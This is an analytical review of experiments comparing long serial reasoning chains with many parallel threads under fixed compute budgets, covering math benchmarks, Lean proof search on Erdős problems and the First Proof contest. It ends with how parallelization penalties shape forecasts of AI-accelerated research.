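The theorems on serial problems show that many short chains can fail where one long chain succeeds, but a contest problem or an open conjecture may not be a serial problem. Several research groups have compared the two approaches by giving a model a fixed compute budget and using it for either one long chain or many short ones, so that total work (W) stays the same while serial depth (D) changes.

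Some results favor one long chain, and others favor many short ones. The experiments differ in how they lengthen the long chain, how they combine the short ones, and what they hold equal.

### Adding "Wait"

The simplest way to lengthen a chain is to replace the model's end marker with the word "Wait", as Budget Forcing does. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three small versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using a set of school arithmetic questions, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. The researchers either added "Wait" a chosen number of times or kept adding it until the reasoning reached an exact length, which they varied from 256 to 16,384 tokens.

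Thinking longer improved accuracy only up to a point. In one test, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average length of thought grew from 385 tokens to 1,100, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000. Ghosal and colleagues call this decline overthinking. When they divided a budget of 16,000 tokens among independent threads and took a majority vote, the vote scored about 22% higher than one method of forcing longer thought and about 47% higher than the other.

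They explain the rise and fall with a simple model in which answers lie on a line and the reward is highest at one point. Let d be the distance from that point to the centre of the model's answers, and let v be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The average reward is then

e^(−d²/2v) / √(2πv)

which is greatest when v = d². If d is 2, the average reward is 0.072 for v = 1.25, 0.121 for v = 4 and 0.074 for v = 25. More spread at first puts more answers near the best point, then scatters them too widely, and the centre of the answers never moves. Ghosal and colleagues sampled several answers after each "Wait" and found that the answers did become more varied. They conclude that the early gain is an illusion, though this goes further than the evidence, because a model that corrects some of its mistakes would also change its answers.

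The comparison also favours threads because the problems are short. If an ordinary answer takes 385 tokens, 16,000 tokens are enough for about forty answers. In a single chain of that length, the model has to use most of the tokens to reconsider an answer it could have given at the start.

### Revising complete answers

A system can ask the model for a complete answer, show it that answer and ask for a better one, instead of extending a single chain of thought. In *The Sequential Edge*, Sharma and Chopra (2025) compared this refinement with majority voting on five open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-235B and Kimi-K2. They used two years of AIME problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. Each run had three, six or nine attempts of up to 4,096 tokens, either independent or each building on the ones before, so six attempts had a budget of 24,576 tokens either way.

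Refinement scored higher in 43 of the 45 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. The largest gap came from Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where six attempts in sequence scored 76.7% and six in parallel scored 30.0%.

Much of that gap probably comes from the 4,096-token limit on each attempt. A 10,000-token solution cannot fit in a single parallel attempt, but a sequential run can spread it over three. On the same problems, Qwen3-235B scored 36.7% with nine parallel attempts and 50.0% with three in sequence. For GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2024, by contrast, six attempts scored 56.7% in sequence and 53.3% in parallel, a difference of one problem in thirty. The experiment is good evidence that threads can be too short, but it provides little evidence about how the two methods compare when threads have room to finish.

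Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, set no such limit and found the opposite. They tested Qwen3 models, models derived from DeepSeek-R1, and Gemini 2.5 on AIME 2025 and on programming problems. With up to eight solutions per problem, parallel attempts did better than sequential ones. The researchers then looked for the reason:

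- Parallel runs ended with a vote, or with a choice based on program tests, while sequential runs returned their last solution. Applying the same selection to the sequential runs did not close the gap.
- Sequential runs had more text in view. But when the researchers put 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before a programming problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 63.2%, compared with 62.2% without it.
- Later solutions in a sequence tended to resemble earlier ones, and this seemed to matter most. With all the earlier solutions in view, Gemini 2.5 Flash eventually thought for less than 2,000 tokens on average before answering again.

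One AIME problem asks how many ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ have cubes that add up to a multiple of 3⁷, with the answer given modulo 1000. Qwen3-14B assumed that the sums of cubes are spread evenly across the possible remainders modulo 3⁷, which gave 3¹¹ = 177,147 triples and an answer of 147 instead of the correct 735. Its next solution made the same assumption in nearly the same words.

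Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions, not equal numbers of tokens. The models could have reasoned at greater depth in the sequential runs, but they mostly did not. Later solutions in a sequence involved less thinking, so the sequential runs, which scored lower, also used less compute.

### Attractors

*Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* describes this behaviour using the term "attractor", which it defines as a set of answers that a run tends to fall into and is then unlikely to leave. The researchers tested three ways of building on earlier answers: summarising and answering again, criticising and revising, and the repeated merging developed by Venkatraman and colleagues. They tried each method with three open models on three sets of problems, two from mathematics and one from games, for a total of 27 combinations.

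On average, 53.8% of runs entered an attractor within their first four states. A state is one answer or, for merging, a population of twelve answers. The rate ranged from 23.3% to 88.7% and was highest for merging, perhaps because reading several answers at once gives a run more chances to settle early.

Settling into an attractor is useful if the answer is right. To estimate how often it does harm, the researchers compared pairs of runs on the same problem that had both ended in attractors. In 15.4% of the pairs, one attractor contained only wrong answers and the other did not. One of the two attractors in each such pair was bad, so at least 7.7% of attractors trapped a run that could have found a right answer. Since 74.7% of runs ended in attractors, escaping the bad ones would raise accuracy by at least 0.747 × 7.7, or about 5.8 percentage points.

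Their remedy is to pick a model at random each time the system needs a new answer, because an attractor that traps one model may not trap another. They mixed GPT-OSS-120B with two much weaker models, Gemma 3 12B and Granite 4.1 8B. The average share of runs caught within four states fell from 53.0% with GPT-OSS-120B alone to 31.8% with the mixture. The share of problems on which a correct answer appeared at some stage was 3.3 percentage points higher for the mixed runs than for the same number of independent attempts by the same mixture.

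Finding a right answer at some stage is easier than ending with it. A simple mixture of models also moved away from correct answers, and GPT-OSS-120B on its own had the best final accuracy. Final accuracy improved only when the researchers used a schedule that balanced the mixture against the strongest model. The gains were 2.2 points on olympiad problems and 2.3 on games. The researchers did not test frontier models, which may settle on an answer less often, or settle on better ones.

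### Tasks with a fixed order of steps

Some tasks require no exploration. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list that paired common words with whole numbers from −99 to 99, then showed them one or more words at a time and had them keep a running total of the values. The models had all the necessary knowledge in the list and a plan in the words they were shown, so they only had to carry it out.

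Small errors matter a great deal on such a task. If each step is right with probability p and one mistake ruins the result, a model has a 50% chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps. That is 69 steps for p = 99% and 693 for p = 99.9%. In practice, accuracy per step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers planted mistakes in the earlier totals, models that answered without reasoning became more likely to make new mistakes, and larger models were just as vulnerable.

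Reasoning models did not have this weakness, and they could process far more words in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four steps, whereas its reasoning counterpart, R1, managed more than 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 more than 2,100. Sinha and colleagues also spent the same number of tokens on parallel answers without a chain of thought and took a majority vote, but this did not match the chain. As with the short chains in the network task, voting could not make up for the missing steps.

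*PetriBench* (2026) also suggests that which arrangement works depends on the task. In one of its tasks, models must find the fewest steps to a given target, and in another they must find all the states a system can reach. Longer reasoning was associated with success on the first task but not consistently on the second. This correlation may not be causal, since models may write more on some problems for other reasons.

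*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt that used reasoning to eight that did not, on programming tests with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The single attempt was 1.3 points more accurate on one benchmark and 1.3 points less accurate on another. On a third, the eight attempts came within 0.2 points of the single attempt's accuracy and took less than half the time.

### A model trained to revise

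In *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model for longer work before testing it. They started with Seed-OSS-36B, an open model from the Chinese company ByteDance, and used reinforcement learning on programming problems. During training, the model's chains of thought grew longer, and its accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of their length. The chains grew because longer solutions more often earned a reward, whereas Ghosal and colleagues made chains longer by inserting a word.

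Zhang and colleagues also trained the model to judge solutions and to revise the ones it rejected. In the sequential version, a thread writes a program and the model judges it eight separate times. If any verdict is negative, the thread revises the program in response to one of the criticisms, for up to 16 rounds. In the parallel version, up to 16 threads each write one program, and the system returns the one with the most favourable verdicts.

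The test set had 456 hard programming problems. A single program took about 60,000 tokens and was right about 34% of the time. The approximate results were as follows:

| Arrangement | Tokens per problem | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 160,000 | 45% |
| Sequential | 160,000 | 49% |
| Sequential, where it levels off | 500,000 | 55% |
| Both, with 16 threads of up to 16 rounds | 7.6 million | 61% |

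Revision did better than fresh attempts at every budget the researchers compared, because a specific criticism identifies what to change. After about half a million tokens, adding rounds of revision stopped helping, but adding threads still improved results. However, it took about fifteen times as many tokens to go from 55% to 61%, a small gain for that much compute.

The parallel version also sometimes failed to select a correct program when it had one. In a separate test of an earlier version with eight threads, at least one program was correct on about 54% of problems, but choosing by the verdicts gave a correct one on only about 48%. A perfect checker would have narrowed or even reversed the gap between parallel and sequential work at small budgets.

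### Frontier models and millions of tokens

The UK AI Security Institute ran the broadest test on frontier models, reported in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026). It covered three generations of Anthropic models, from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.6, and three generations of OpenAI models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The models could use tools on the mathematical problems and submit an answer up to 999 times. Compaction began once the text in view passed 130,000 tokens.

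The researchers then compared one run on the full budget with two, five or ten runs that split the same budget equally. A set of runs counted as successful if at least one run found a right answer.

| Benchmark | Total budget | One run | Ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 10 million | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 million | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 10 million | 65.7% | 72.0% |
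| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 million | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench (medical advice, scored by rubric) | 10 million | 50.1% | 78.4% |

On the expert questions, ten runs sharing a token budget began to outperform a single run with the same total budget at about 219,000 tokens. On FrontierMath, this happened only at 9 to 10 million tokens. With smaller budgets, a tenth of the tokens was too little for a run to get far enough. Even at 10 million tokens, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. Across all five benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget.

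This is the best evidence so far that recent models can make good use of a long run on mathematics, but it comes from only 12 problems. Testing six models on them gives 72 model-problem pairs, and the average lead of ten runs over one is equivalent to two of those pairs.

The ten-million-token budget also includes input, which the model rereads at every call. A hundred calls with 100,000 input tokens each would use up the budget on input alone. D is therefore much smaller than the budget suggests, and McFadyen and colleagues do not separate input tokens from written ones.

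Many of the long runs did not use their whole budget either. The software stopped a run after three or more consecutive answers with the same meaning, which ended 94% of the FrontierMath runs in which the model received no feedback. Ten separate runs could use tokens that a single run left unused, so both arrangements had the same allowance but not necessarily the same compute. The single run still did nearly as well as the ten separate runs.

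### Proof search on open Erdős problems

Open problems are a more demanding test, and Lean rejects wrong proofs, so the system doesn't have to pick a correct one out of many attempts. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports running Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus on 353 open Erdős problems that had already been stated in Lean. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each.

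The system that solved them was elaborate. Its subagents, running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, shared a database of partial proofs. A cheaper model ranked these by how promising they looked, and new work started from the higher-ranked ones. The subagents could also pass individual steps to AlphaProof, a separate program trained to find proofs in Lean.

Afterwards, the researchers tried a much simpler agent on the nine solved problems. Each of its subagents writes part of a proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. At the end of an episode, the subagent adds a note on what it has learned, and the next episode starts from the current file and that note. Subagents share nothing with each other, so they are independent threads with summary handoffs inside each.

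It also solved all nine. The main comparison includes detailed costs for six of the problems. The elaborate agent was two to five times cheaper on problems 125 and 138, but about half as cost-efficient as the simple one on the other four. Problem 125 concerns sums of two numbers, one with only 0s and 1s as digits in base 3 and the other with only 0s and 1s in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers, however far one counts, and the answer is no.

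The elaborate agent had already solved all nine problems, so the comparison could not show whether the simple agent would have solved any of the other 344. It also does not isolate the effect of serial depth, because the two agents differ in how they share work and in whether they can call AlphaProof. Smaller Gemini models in the simple loop solved none of the problems, so model quality mattered more than the choice of arrangement.

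In October, *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) used some of the same problems to test the effect of attempt length directly. Its system, from Meta, is also a simple loop around Lean. When Lean rejects a proof, the model summarizes its progress and failed approaches, then continues. An attempt can be very long, with as many as 1,123 summaries in one successful run.

They compared the systems on five Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout. The costs in this table are averages over successful searches only.

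| System | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| h1, one long attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| Simple AlphaProof Nexus agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| Elaborate AlphaProof Nexus agent | 76% | $317 |

Part of h1's lead may come from its better tools for searching Lean's library, so comparing h1 with itself is a fairer test of length. One long attempt reached an 82.5% success rate at $138 per problem, including the cost of failures, while matching or beating that rate with three separate attempts cost $202. At larger budgets, repeated attempts reached higher success rates than a single one. The researchers left problem 125 out of the comparison. All sixteen h1 attempts at it failed, although the elaborate agent had solved it.

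The number of steps between summaries also mattered. Gemini 3 Flash solved 50 of 100 undergraduate contest problems with one step between summaries, 72 with ten, and 60 with 200. Long attempts did best at the intermediate setting, so h1's advantage comes from long work carried forward through summaries rather than from a single unbroken chain.

Better models can matter more than all these differences. The elaborate AlphaProof Nexus agent proved 44 of 492 conjectures about number sequences, or 9%. Three months later, according to *OEIS Open* (2026), newer models run in a simple loop resolved between 22% and 30% of them at a similar cost.

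### Why do the results conflict?

| Comparison | Held equal | How the chain grew | How threads gave one answer | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | 16,000 tokens | "Wait" | Majority vote | Threads |
| Sharma and Chopra | Up to 36,864 tokens | Revision | Majority vote | Chain |
| Gu and colleagues | Up to 8 solutions | Answering again | Vote or program tests | Threads |
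| Sinha and colleagues | Tokens | Chain of thought | Majority vote | Chain |
| Zhang and colleagues | 160,000 tokens | Trained revision | Trained verifier | Chain |
| McFadyen and colleagues, FrontierMath | 10 million tokens, with input | Tools and summaries | Any right answer counts | Threads, narrowly; chain for the newest models |
| Moalla and colleagues | Dollars | Lean feedback and summaries | Any accepted proof counts | Chain, until budgets grow |

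Comparing the length of each thread with what the problem needs resolves much of the disagreement. Suppose a model never solves a problem in 50,000 tokens, solves it 10% of the time in 100,000 and 40% of the time in a million. With a budget of a million tokens and a perfect checker, twenty threads of 50,000 tokens always fail. Ten threads of 100,000 succeed with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, which is better than the 40% of a single chain. An experimenter who tried only one way of dividing the budget could therefore find either approach better, depending on the thread length chosen.

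Most of the small experiments choose an answer by majority vote instead of using a perfect checker like the one in this example. With a vote, the ten threads would lose much of their advantage, because on average only one of them would have the right answer. Merging the threads with a model trained for synthesis, as PaCoRe does, would no longer test independent threads.

How a chain is lengthened matters just as much. An inserted "Wait" gives a model no information about what is wrong with its answer, whereas a Lean error or a criticism from a model trained to find faults does. The chains that did well on hard problems mostly had such feedback, or tools for finding errors. Comparing a chain that uses Lean with threads that don't would therefore mix the value of depth with the value of feedback. Moalla and colleagues avoided this by giving both arrangements the same tools.

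Experiments on a single unbroken chain have been far shorter than the longest runs. Those by Ghosal, Sharma and Gu used thousands or tens of thousands of tokens per thread, which take a few minutes to write at 50 tokens a second. The tests that reached millions of tokens relied on summaries, separate rounds of revision or both. One reason is the computing time that long chains require. Zhang and colleagues found that when responses averaged 100,000 tokens, one step of reinforcement learning took about four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips.

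## What can reported hours tell us about returns to serial depth?

Returns to serial depth are the gain in success from a longer dependent path when the number of threads is held fixed. A duration alone does not measure this gain. A company that reports longer runs and better results has usually changed several things at once, whereas a controlled experiment can hold the budget fixed and change only the length of each thread.

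Suppose a system solved 2% of a set of hard problems last year, in one hour each, and solves about 15% this year, in four hours each. Any of these changes could explain the figures:

- The model now writes one thread four times as long, and the extra reasoning raises its chance of success from 2% to 15%.
- Two threads run in parallel, and each makes four fresh one-hour attempts. Eight attempts at 2% succeed with probability 1 − 0.98⁸, or 14.9%.
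- A newer model solves 15% of the problems in the first hour and gains nothing from the other three.
- Staff run the system eight times on each problem and count it as solved if any run succeeds, but report the length of one run.

Only the gain from running a thread longer is a return to depth, and real reports mix it with gains from other changes. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run had an average width in the thousands, and OpenAI switched its agents to a further trained model during the run. Google's curves for Deep Think plot success against total compute, which can grow without any thread getting longer.

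A long wait for a solution is also weak evidence of returns to serial depth. In run (d) of the earlier examples, a model makes fresh attempts of eighteen minutes each. If each succeeds with probability 2%, the first success takes 50 attempts on average, or fifteen hours. A report that the system "solved the problem after fifteen hours" would be true, even though the successful attempt lasted eighteen minutes. With fresh attempts, the chance of success in the next hour stays constant, whereas it would tend to rise with the hours already spent on the problem if later work built on earlier work.

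### Doubling depth or doubling threads

Let p(D) be the probability that one thread of depth D solves a given problem. With N independent threads and a perfect checker, the earlier formula gives a success rate of 1 − (1 − p(D))^N, which is about N × p(D) when that product is small. Doubling the number of threads then roughly doubles the chance of success, so doubling the depth does better only if it more than doubles p. The exact condition, for every N, is that p(2D) exceeds 2p(D) − p(D)², the chance that at least one of two threads of the original depth succeeds.

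If a thread of length D succeeds with probability p(D) = 0.02, at least one of two independent threads succeeds with probability 3.96%. Doubling the length of one thread is a better use of the tokens than running a second if it raises the success rate to 5%, but not if it raises it only to 3%. A chart of success against hours would rise in both cases.

If p grows in proportion to D^a, more depth is better than more threads when a is above 1. The 5% case has a ≈ 1.3 and the 3% case has a ≈ 0.58. The exponent can change with D, as in the earlier example where threads of 50,000 tokens always failed but longer ones sometimes succeeded.

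Extra depth also takes longer than extra width, so a team with a deadline might choose more threads even in the 5% case.

### Shared errors, weak checkers and attention costs

Threads from one model often make the same mistake. Suppose a problem is easy to misread, and there is a 50% chance that all the threads misread it and fail. Otherwise, each thread independently has a 4% chance of success. A single thread still succeeds 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds is only 49.2% with a hundred threads and 50.0% with two hundred.

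Now suppose that doubling the depth lets the system correct the misreading in half of these cases. A single thread's average success rate rises only to 3%, so the simple rule favours more threads. But at least one of a hundred longer threads succeeds 73.7% of the time. When threads share errors, extra depth can help a system with many threads far more than its effect on one thread suggests. This advantage disappears if longer thought only reinforces the shared error instead of correcting it.

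A weak checker also changes the comparison. The table uses the checker from an earlier example, which passes every correct proof and 5% of incorrect ones. The system returns one of the passing proofs at random.

| Arrangement | Perfect checker | Weak checker |
|---|---|---|
| 16 threads, p = 2% | 27.6% | 19.8% |
| 32 threads, p = 2% | 47.6% | 26.0% |
| 16 threads of twice the depth, p = 3% | 38.6% | 27.9% |
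| 16 threads of twice the depth, p = 5% | 56.0% | 41.3% |

With the weak checker, greater depth is better than more threads even in the 3% case. Adding threads produces more wrong proofs as well as more right ones, so the share of passing proofs that are right stays at 29%. Raising p to 3% lifts that share to 38%, assuming that long wrong proofs are no more likely to pass than short ones. If the checker passed 10% of long wrong proofs, the share would fall to 24%.

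Checkers make such errors on research problems. In *ProofCouncil*, Schmitt, Gehrunger and colleagues (2026) describe an agent in which one model writes and revises a proof and another criticises it. On one problem, a critic that had followed the proof through earlier versions accepted it in seven rounds, while a critic with no memory of those versions rejected it every time. Human referees agreed with the second critic that the proof was incomplete. On another problem, a critic accepted a proof that the referees rejected, and on a third, a critic kept rejecting a proof that they judged correct apart from minor revisions.

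The computation needed for attention grows with the square of a thread's length, which favours running several threads over one longer one. If attention makes up half of a thread's computation, doubling the thread's length triples the total. The same computing power could run three of the original threads, which together succeed with probability 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9%, higher than even the 5% case. Summary handoffs avoid most of this extra computation.

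### What each structure would imply

If a run were known to be a single chain, its success rate would be p(D), and a rise with hours would be a return to depth, as long as the model, the problems and the checker stayed the same. Such a rise would not necessarily show that the model had used its earlier text. Doubling the hours would raise a 2% success rate to 3.96% even if the model started again from nothing halfway through. Only a larger rise would show that the second half of the chain was worth more than a fresh attempt.

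When a system passes its work on through summaries, a rise in success reflects both the value of further work and the quality of the summaries. A flat result is harder to interpret, because longer thought may not help with the problem, or the summaries may have dropped the facts that would have made it useful. Varying the number of steps between summaries, as Moalla and colleagues did with h1, helps distinguish these two explanations.

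If a system runs N independent threads and has a success rate of S, each thread's chance of success is 1 − (1 − S)^(1/N). If the success rate of sixteen threads rises from 27.6% to 38.6% when the hours double, each thread's chance has risen from 2% to 3%. This is a return to depth, but adding sixteen more threads would have raised the system's success rate more. The calculation requires N, because a success rate of 27.6% could also come from four threads at 7.8% each or sixty-four at 0.5%.

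The effect of serial depth is hardest to isolate when a system pools results between rounds, because an extra round lengthens the dependent path, adds a new set of threads and gives the system another chance to select among ideas. An experimenter could measure the value of building on earlier results by comparing the pooled run with one that has the same number of threads and rounds but passes nothing from one round to the next.

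Ansatz, a system from the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), combines pooled work with handoffs. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*. Parallel workers submit claims to a verifier, and accepted claims enter a shared graph. A second graph records plans, obstacles and dead ends. A separate curator agent scores how promising each direction looks, and the workers consult the scores when choosing their next step. A new worker session recovers what it needs from these records, so the investigation can continue beyond any one context window.

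Each accepted claim in Ansatz lists the claims that its proof relies on. A reader could use these lists to find the longest chain of results behind a proof. That chain would leave out the influence of failed attempts, which the second graph records in part. A reader would learn much less about such a run from its hours than from the two graphs.

### First Proof's second round

First Proof's second round, in May and June 2026, produced an unusually full public record of how AI systems work on research problems. In the first round, participants ran their own systems. The introduction to Kolda's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* quotes an account in which several submissions appeared to come from weeklong dialogues that mathematicians had checked, and a week in such a case includes time people spent thinking.

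*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes new rules, under which the organisers ran every system themselves on ten problems with unpublished proofs of at most eight pages. Each system had 24 hours and one attempt, with no further interaction. It had to log its input, output and reasoning tokens, and the organisers could publish the logs, outputs and code. For a separate community experiment, whose results they did not plan to verify, they asked participants for a complete transcript showing all human involvement and a record of resources used, such as the number or cost of tokens.

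Two or three expert referees graded each anonymous solution. In the table, a pass means the editors rated the solution essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

| System | Main model | Passes | Output tokens | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 | 18.9 million | $3,186 | 22.9 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 20.1 million | $4,799 | 23.1 |
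| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, one query per problem | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 | 0.47 million | $117 | 5.8 |
| Princeton Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 78.4 million | $1,014 | 7.8 |

Even here the hours are not directly comparable. The three academic systems worked on the problems concurrently, so their figures are the duration of the whole run. ChatGPT's 5.8 hours are the total time for nine separate queries, which averaged 39 minutes each. Technical faults also affected the results. ProofCouncil lost one problem to errors in OpenAI's service, and the Momus team reported signs that timeouts had corrupted its run.

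The UCLA system passed the same five problems as the single queries but used about 43 times as many output tokens. ProofCouncil passed six of the nine problems it could attempt, compared with four for the single queries, but cost about thirty times as much. One of its two extra passes was a novel proof about a randomly disturbed heat equation, which all three referees rated essentially flawless.

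ProofCouncil's lead cannot be attributed to depth alone. Its author model adds depth by revising one proof over many rounds, but it can also consult three models in parallel and ask an agent to run calculations. A critic, which starts afresh every three rounds, provides a check that a single query lacks. Before the contest, Schmitt and colleagues raised the limit from 10 rounds to 200, but they also changed the problems and some of the prompts between trials.

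According to GPT-5.5 Pro's review of the logs of those trials, some problems were solved only after several rounds of feedback, but the system often kept patching one gap without getting closer to a proof. Schmitt and colleagues suggest running several author–critic pairs in parallel to avoid getting stuck this way, though this would cost substantially more.

In ProofCouncil's contest run, the six problems it passed took an average of 1.25 million output tokens, compared with 3.8 million for the three it failed. The system stops when the critics accept a proof, so it finishes easy problems early and keeps working on hard ones. In such a run, problems that took more hours would have a lower success rate even if every extra hour helped.

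According to the logs, the nine timed single queries to Pro produced about 400,000 output tokens in 5.8 hours, or 19 a second. At that rate, three hours would produce about 210,000 tokens and cost about $55. That is well below the 1 million tokens and $100 at the lower end of Leech and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's October results. The two estimates may differ because the models differ, or because the log does not count all the tokens that Pro generates internally. Because the log was kept outside the model, we also can't use it to determine how many threads Pro ran.

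The Ansatz results on the same ten problems show why the checker matters. Jiang and colleagues, who include many of the developers of the UCLA contest system, recorded passes on all ten. Nine of the passes relied on Ansatz's own model verifier, and the tenth was a partial result that their criterion accepted. They note that these outcomes include continued searches and are not equivalent to expert validation.

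In the third round, in October, a single query to GPT-6 Astra solved seven of ten new problems for $36, according to First Proof (2026). ProofCouncil solved nine for $1,888. The time limit was again 24 hours, so a longer limit cannot explain the higher scores. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five models in the new ProofCouncil, including GPT-6 Astra Pro and Claude Fable 5.1. The problems and the scoring had also changed, and *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the rounds or attributing the gap between the two systems to the software around the model.

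### Disclosures that would separate the cases

A developer could make its reported hours much more informative by publishing:

- when each thread started and stopped, and how many tokens it wrote;
- what text each thread received from earlier ones;
- which version of the model ran at each stage;
- every attempt on every problem, including failures, with the reason each one stopped;
- who or what checked the results, and whether a person chose among them.

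The first two items are enough to draw the graph of a run and calculate W and D. This need not be difficult, since the software library behind ProofCouncil already represents an agent as a graph in which each call waits for the results it needs, with loops unrolled into successive rounds. The other items would show how much of the success came from a better model or from selection.

To measure returns to depth directly, the developer would need to run the same model on the same problems with N threads of depth D, then with twice the threads, with twice the depth, and with both doubled. In the example above, sixteen threads succeed 27.6% of the time and thirty-two succeed 47.6%. If sixteen threads of twice the depth reached 56.0%, doubling depth would help more than doubling threads. It would help less if they reached only 38.6%.

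Such a test takes at least as long as the runs it measures. In Sequoia Capital's interview, OpenAI's Noam Brown said that evaluating a model that thinks for 1,500 hours takes 1,500 hours. His colleague Alex Wei had used that number as a rough figure for how long a mathematician spends on a research problem, about a thousand times as long as on an olympiad problem.

More chips do not make a single thread finish sooner, but they are needed to run enough threads for a clear answer. Distinguishing a 3% success rate from a 5% one might take 400 runs, which would produce about 12 successes at 3% and 20 at 5%, give or take about four by chance. At 50 tokens a second and $30 per million tokens, one thread of 1,500 hours costs $8,100, so 400 would cost about $3.2 million. They could all run at once and finish in nine weeks, but by then the developer might have a newer model.

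A developer can get data for many shorter lengths from one set of long runs by recording how many had succeeded after 10 hours, 100 hours and so on. The shorter figures may be slightly misleading if the model works at a different pace when it has more time. Extrapolating from short runs to long ones is riskier, because if a problem needs a long argument, every run may fail until the threads are long enough.

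### Many AI researchers, or fewer for longer?

The same trade-off appears in forecasts of how fast AI systems could improve AI. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* asks how much progress would accelerate if a million AIs, each better than the best human researchers, worked on it. Experts disagree widely, partly because nobody knows how much a million researchers can achieve working in parallel.

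Many models represent this with a parallelization penalty. N workers count as N^λ workers, where λ is below 1. A smaller λ means a harsher penalty:

| λ | 50 workers count as | A million workers count as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4.8 | 251 |
| 0.7 | 15.5 | 15,800 |
| 1 (no penalty) | 50 | 1,000,000 |

In the discussion of *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D*, one contributor uses 0.4 as an example of a strong penalty. Fifty times as many workers would then increase speed roughly fivefold, whereas running the same workers fifty times as fast would increase it fiftyfold. Another contributor suggests that the penalty might be harsh because a thousand AI research groups might find the same twenty insights fifty times over, and because coordinating the groups could become disproportionately hard.

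Suppose a laboratory has a fixed budget and can either run N AI researchers for a month or half as many for two months. If output grows in proportion to time, the smaller group produces 2^(1−λ) times as much, which is 52% more for λ = 0.4 and 23% more for λ = 0.7. But the result arrives a month later, which may matter more to a company in a race.

But output may not grow in proportion to time. If it grows as D^a, the smaller group does better only when a is greater than λ. With the exponents from the proof example, the 5% case (a ≈ 1.3) favours fewer researchers working for longer whether λ is 0.4 or 0.7. The 3% case (a ≈ 0.58) favours them when λ is 0.4 but the larger group when λ is 0.7. To decide how to divide its computing power, a laboratory therefore needs to know how quickly extra researchers become redundant, as well as whether longer runs achieve more.

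The penalty's effect on a forecast also depends on the other assumptions. Kannegieter found that, with a penalty of 0.7, Tom Davidson's model of AI takeoff gave full automation in 2027 under aggressive settings and in 2040 under best-guess settings.

There are good reasons to doubt that a single exponent can describe research on every scale. In the shared-misreading example, going from one thread to two nearly doubled the chance of success, but going from one hundred to two hundred added less than a percentage point. The effective λ fell from almost 1 to about 0.02. Some models also apply the exponent to total research effort, which penalises faster researchers as if they were extra ones. If AI coding tools let the same team work twice as fast, no more work is happening in parallel, so there is no reason to apply the penalty.

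Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* considers how far advances in technology could make research easier to divide. The version posted on LessWrong sets out three cases. If methods for dividing research improve at least as fast as the research effort grows, automation can still lead to explosive progress. If they improve more slowly than the effort but faster than the technology that effort produces, progress still becomes explosive, but more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

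Shared lemma graphs such as Prove2Me and Ansatz are early examples of such methods, but they do not shorten the wait that Brown described. If each improvement to a model needs a 1,500-hour test before the next can begin, a laboratory can complete only five tests a year, whether it has a hundred AI researchers or a million. Epoch AI notes that automated research could also speed up because individual AIs become more capable, not just because there are more of them. Better judgement about which experiments to run would make each of the five tests more informative.
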